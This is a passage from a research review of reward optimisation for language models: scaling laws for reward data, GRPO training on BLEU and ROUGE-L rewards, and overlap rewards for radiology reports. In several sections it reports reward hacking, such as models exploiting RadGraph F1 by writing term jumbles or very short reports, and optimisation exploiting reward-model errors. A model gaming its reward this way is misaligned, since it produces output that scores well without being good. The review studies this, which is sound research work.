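Another is to collect more human comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much this helps. As in the earlier work by Gao and colleagues, a large reward model, here with 70 billion parameters, stood in for people. The researchers trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, used each one to select among up to 8,192 responses, and recorded the highest true quality reached at any n. If M is the number of comparisons, this peak closely followed

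$$a + b\sqrt{\ln M}$$

where a and b are constants fitted to the data.

More data always helped, but with sharply diminishing returns. On this formula, matching the improvement from 600 to 300,000 comparisons a second time would take about 1.2 billion. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model and would put the number at 150 million. Aouad and colleagues also derived a limit on the gain in quality from any policy with a KL budget of K:

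$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, a larger budget can't raise the limit, and the extra optimisation may only exploit errors. Under this theory, the KL budget should therefore increase with the logarithm of the amount of data.

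Developers can also collect new comparisons of the policy's current outputs during training and use them to retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit under simplifying assumptions. If training covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, the final quality is βd ln k higher than with a single stage. They did not test this prediction.

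ROUGE can't be retrained in this way, because its formula has no learned parameters to fit to new judgements. The closest equivalent is to add more references per document, which would let ROUGE credit more of the valid wordings. More references would still not let ROUGE-1 detect when a summary reverses who did what to whom, because ROUGE-1 ignores word order.

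## When an overlap reward improves a model

In 2025, two groups used GRPO to train language models on word-overlap rewards, with opposite results. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU, and their models improved nearly as much as with a reward model. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) used ROUGE-L, and GPT-4 rated their models lower after training than before. Both groups trained models to answer general requests at length, not to summarise, so the results are only indirect evidence about summarisation.

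### Training on BLEU

BLEU measures precision for runs of one to four words. If p₁ to p₄ are the clipped shares of the candidate's n-grams that occur in the reference, c is the candidate's length and r is the reference's, then

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\ e^{1-r/c}\right) \times \left(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

The first factor, the brevity penalty, lowers the score of a candidate that is shorter than the reference.

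Before training any models, Chang and colleagues checked how often BLEU gives the higher score to the answer that people prefer. They took about 900 pairs of chatbot answers that users of Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, had judged, and left out ties. Language models wrote the reference answers.

| Method of choosing | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Always the longer answer | 65.1% |
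| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B (a very small model) | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, so BLEU trails it by between 1.4 and 3.4 points. With a single reference written by Claude, ROUGE-L agreed with people about as well as BLEU did.

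This is much higher than the 57% that Stiennon and colleagues found for ROUGE on Reddit summaries. Better references may explain part of the difference, but the comparisons were probably also easier. Chatbot Arena usually pairs answers from two different models, which can differ a lot in quality, whereas GRPO compares several answers from the same model. The 74% may therefore overstate how well BLEU works during training.

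Chang and colleagues started with a pool of 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, each with a reference answer. People wrote 45% of the references, and models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. The researchers ran each starting model on the whole pool, then trained it on the 5,000 prompts where its answers had the lowest BLEU scores. GPT-4.1-mini then judged the trained models on four benchmarks of general requests. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

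| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, 8-billion-parameter reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Next-word prediction, same number of steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's own instruction-trained version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

The random reward barely helped the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one, so the gains came from BLEU and not just from running GRPO. BLEU came within 2.4 points of the reward model on both Qwen models and slightly beat it on Llama. BLEU is also up to 48 times faster to compute than the reward model.

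However, ordinary next-word prediction on the same references did as well as the BLEU reward on Llama and better on both Qwen models. BLEU looks stronger in the paper's main table because next-word prediction gets only one pass through the data there, reaching 40.0 on the 7B model. In the comparison above, it gets nine passes to match GRPO's number of updates. The results are good evidence for BLEU as a substitute for a reward model that needs fewer resources, but weak evidence for preferring it to fine-tuning when references are available.

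Two of the authors also compared the answers that the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B gave to 120 prompts, without knowing which was which. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. The second annotator preferred the other model's answer in the remaining 47.5% and, because the 52.5% includes ties, may have preferred that model overall. Still, this is far from the collapse in readability that Paulus and colleagues reported in 2017.

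The BLEU-trained model also didn't seem unusually inaccurate. Chang and colleagues split its answers into individual claims and checked each against web search results. On three sets of questions, the results supported 64%, 85% and 49% of its claims, compared with 56%, 82% and 45% for the model trained with the reward model. They did not report the starting model's figures, so it is unclear whether training on BLEU improved accuracy.

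After the 7B model was trained with BLEU as the reward, 27% of its answers began with "Certainly!", compared with fewer than 1% of the references. Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a habit the Qwen models already had, since the reward did not favour the word.

### Training on ROUGE-L

Li and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They used about 29,500 prompts from three datasets. ELI5 contains questions and answers from a Reddit forum, Alpaca contains answers from an older OpenAI model, and LongForm pairs existing documents with machine-written instructions.

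The paper that introduced PrefBERT compared ROUGE-L with three other rewards: BERTScore, PrefBERT and a general reward model that doesn't use references. PrefBERT is a 150-million-parameter model that reads the reference and the answer and predicts a quality rating. It was trained on about 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5.

GPT-4 rated the resulting answers on the same scale. For the 3B models, four of the authors also rated answers to 150 prompts without seeing the models' names.

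| Training | GPT-4, 1.5B | GPT-4, 3B | People, 3B | Words per answer, 3B | Repeated word pairs, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 | 4.7% |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 | 8.6% |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 | 4.6% |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 | 4.3% |
| General reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 | 4.2% |
| Next-word prediction | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 | 8.3% |

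GPT-4 rated the 3B model slightly lower and the 1.5B model much lower after they were trained on ROUGE-L. The human raters, however, rated the 3B model slightly higher than before.

The overall averages are hard to trust, though. PrefBERT's overall average of 3.36 is lower than its average on each of the three datasets, which is impossible if it summarises the same ratings. Weighting the datasets equally, since each supplied 50 prompts, gives 3.27 for the starting model, 3.20 for ROUGE-L and 3.55 for PrefBERT. On either calculation, people rated the starting model and the ROUGE-L model about the same. Most of the evidence of real harm comes from the 1.5B model, which no person rated.

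Training on ROUGE-L also nearly doubled the share of repeated word pairs, and the raters found the answers generic and sometimes repetitive. Next-word prediction on the same references increased repetition almost as much, so the references may be part of the cause.

The model probably did learn what ROUGE-L rewards, but this seems to have been of little use to readers. Li and colleagues suggest instead that ROUGE-L was too weak a signal, because the reward rose by only 0.05 during training. But that is five points on the usual 100-point scale, more than the 3.6-point gain in ROUGE-L that accompanied the drop in readability in 2017. GRPO can also turn small differences in reward into large updates.

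### Possible reasons for the difference

The two experiments differ in metric, references, starting models, prompts and judges, and neither group varied all of these. What follows is therefore inference, though some of the side experiments help.

BLEU and ROUGE-L reward different things. Here are their scores for four candidates against the reference "the court rejected the appeal on monday".

| Candidate | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
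|---|---|---|
| on monday the court rejected the appeal | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| the court rejected the appeal on | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| the court upheld the appeal on monday | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| judges dismissed his challenge this week | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BLEU penalises "upheld" much more, because a wrong word in the middle of a sentence breaks several longer runs of matching words. It therefore ranks the true reordering above the false sentence, which ROUGE-L does not. But it also scores the truncated sentence in the first row above the complete one and gives the paraphrase zero, so a model could exploit it in much the same way.

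Chang and colleagues trained a model on the harmonic mean of BLEU and ROUGE-L, but none on ROUGE-L alone. With five references per prompt and the 1,000 hardest prompts, the model scored 41.6, compared with 44.2 for BLEU with the same number of references and 34.3 for the starting model. Including ROUGE-L made the reward somewhat worse, but the model still improved a great deal, so the choice of metric probably explains only part of the disagreement.

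The quality of the references seems to matter more. Next-word prediction is a rough test of that quality because it trains a model to imitate the references directly. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 34.3 to 45.8 on Chang and colleagues' references. On Li and colleagues' references, it lowered the 3B model's rating from 3.59 to 2.59, and the raters described its answers as vague and oversimplified. In both studies, the overlap reward changed the models' scores in the same direction as imitation did, at least according to the automatic judges.

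Li and colleagues attribute the drop in ratings after ROUGE-L training partly to the casual and sometimes inaccurate answers on Reddit. Their results for the 1.5B model support this, as its rating fell by 0.95 on the Reddit questions, compared with 0.40 on Alpaca and 0.28 on LongForm. Their results for the 3B model do not, because its rating fell by about 0.2 on all three datasets.

A stronger model does not necessarily write better references for an overlap reward. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with BLEU as the reward and references from several sources, using the 1,000 hardest prompts each time.

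| Source of references | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Original dataset (people and models) | 45.3 |
| Five sources together | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

References from Llama-3.1-8B worked almost as well as Claude's, although Llama is a much weaker model. Training with Gemini's references hardly improved the starting model, probably because they were too long. They averaged 670 tokens, while the model could write at most 512 during training. Against an average Gemini reference, the brevity penalty would multiply the score of even a 512-token output by about 0.73, so adding any text would often have raised the reward.

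Poor references can't be the whole explanation, because PrefBERT uses the same references as ROUGE-L and training with it still led to better answers. PrefBERT predicts quality, so it can give a high rating to an answer that differs from the reference. Because ROUGE-L can't do this, it probably needs better references than PrefBERT does.

Whether a reference is good enough also depends on the model being trained. Chang and colleagues used models with little or no training in following instructions, so most of the references were probably better than the models' own answers. Li and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions, and imitating a Reddit comment could easily make such a model worse. In Chang and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-7B trained on BLEU still scored more than six points below the developer's instruction-trained version, which suggests that the same reward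 might have lowered that version's score. This remains a guess, because they deliberately left the instruction-trained versions out of their training experiments.

Training on hard prompts, where the model's first answer had little overlap with the reference, clearly helped. With BLEU as the reward and 1,000 prompts in each set, the average score was 45.3 after training on the hardest prompts, 40.7 on a random selection, 38.8 on prompts of medium difficulty and 33.4 on the easiest, which is slightly below the starting model. On easy prompts, the answer already resembles the reference, and closer imitation may only change the wording. The choice of prompts made much less difference when the reward came from a reward model. Li and colleagues did not select prompts by difficulty, but that can't explain why their model got worse, since Chang and colleagues' model still gained more than six points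 with a random selection.

The judges' preference for long answers explains less than one might expect. It clearly distorted one of Li and colleagues' results. The 3B model trained with the general reward model wrote 710-word answers, which GPT-4 rated highest among the 3B models and people rated second lowest. But the ROUGE-L model's answers were only 6% shorter than the starting model's. Chang and colleagues measured answer length for three versions of each starting model, trained with one pass of next-word prediction, the BLEU reward or the reward model. For all three starting models, the version with the longest answers had the lowest benchmark score. PrefBERT may have benefited somewhat from the judges' preference, since it lengthened answers by a third.

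GPT-4 and the human raters may also have shared other preferences. The PrefBERT-trained model's answers used headings and lists far more often than the starting model's, and the raters found them more readable. In one published example, the models were asked who a certain person is. The PrefBERT-trained model described a technology entrepreneur, while the starting model and a much larger Qwen model both described a film actor. The paper's commentary praises the first answer for its depth and does not mention that the answers conflict. A higher rating from these raters is therefore weak evidence of factual accuracy.

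### Overlap rewards for radiology reports

Chest X-ray reports are a more favourable case for overlap rewards. Radiologists use many standard phrases, so a report that shares long runs of words with the reference will often describe the same findings. Writing a report from an image is not summarisation, but researchers in this field have compared overlap rewards directly with rewards for clinical content.

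They mostly measure clinical accuracy with an F1 score. An automatic labeller labels each report for 14 categories, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. The score measures how well the labels for the generated report match those for the radiologist's. Another score, RadGraph F1, measures how well the medical terms in the two reports, and the relations between those terms, match.

In *REVA-PO*, Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model with BLEU as the only reward. Its clinical F1 rose from 0.474 to 0.506. With RadGraph F1 as the reward, it rose only to 0.480, even though RadGraph F1 was designed to measure medical content. Rewarding clinical F1 directly made training collapse early. The scores varied widely between reports on the same image, which Guo and colleagues think made the updates unstable.

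BLEU also became a better guide to clinical accuracy during reinforcement learning. BLEU and clinical F1 agreed on whether a sampled report was better or worse than its group's average in 75.6% of cases before training and 80.5% afterwards. If the model had been exploiting BLEU at the expense of clinical accuracy, this agreement should have fallen.

The result depended on the strength of the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point. Guo and colleagues relaxed the penalty for good reports, tightened it for bad ones, and periodically returned to the version that had done best on validation data. With a fixed penalty, clinical F1 reached only 0.484. With no penalty, it fell to 0.463, lower than before training. An overlap reward that improves a model with a KL penalty may therefore make it worse without one.

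Guo and colleagues constructed a report from a jumble of repeated medical terms to show why RadGraph F1 is easier to exploit than BLEU. The jumble scores 0.75 on RadGraph F1, while a well-written report with the right findings scores 0.50. On BLEU, the jumble scores only 0.03 and the good report 0.17, because BLEU depends on word order.

In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained with the same score, RadGraph F1, as its reward exploited it in a different way, by writing very short reports. No other metric improved. With GLEU, a variant of BLEU, as the reward, all seven of their metrics improved, including several that measure clinical content. The best reward overall was RadCliQ, which combines BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and the similarity of the reports' clinical labels, and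 which gave the best results on four of the seven metrics. RadGraph F1 was thus useful when combined with other measures, though the model exploited it when it was the only reward.

Rewarding a model for both clinical accuracy and overlap can involve a trade-off. In *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model with clinical F1 as the reward and tried adding a version of BLEU that counts only single words and word pairs. They evaluated the reports with ordinary BLEU.

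| Reward | Clinical F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.385 | 0.094 |
| Clinical F1 only | 0.514 | 0.046 |
| Clinical F1 and overlap from the start | 0.510 | 0.081 |
| Clinical F1 first, overlap added later | 0.516 | 0.097 |

The clinical reward alone greatly improved clinical F1 but halved BLEU. Adding an overlap reward in a second phase restored BLEU without lowering clinical F1. Lu and colleagues conclude that mixing the two rewards from the start forces the model to sacrifice accuracy for style. Their evidence is a difference of 0.004 to 0.006 in clinical F1, which could easily be noise, as they give no margins of error. The effect on BLEU is much clearer. The same kind of classifier supplied both the reward and the evaluation, so the clinical gains may be partly specific to that classifier. Guo and colleagues' gain doesn't have this problem, because their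 reward did not include clinical F1.

*Beyond N-grams* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used the opposite order. Its reward at first consisted mainly of BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR (another overlap metric) and a capped bonus for medical keywords. During training, the weight shifted to a language model's score for each report's accuracy, relevance and completeness against the reference. Adding this score raised ROUGE-L from 0.258 to 0.271 on the largest dataset, so it did not conflict with overlap. But the comparison used only ROUGE-L, which was itself part of the reward, so it can't show whether the reports became more accurate or whether this order is better than Lu and colleagues'.

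Zhang et al. and Mei et al. also used mixed rewards for their recent summarisers, so neither study isolates the effect of ROUGE on a modern summariser. If the pattern in these experiments carries over, ROUGE should work best as a reward where summaries follow a fixed style and the references are better than the model's own output, and worst on collections such as XSum, where the references often contain details that the article does not support.
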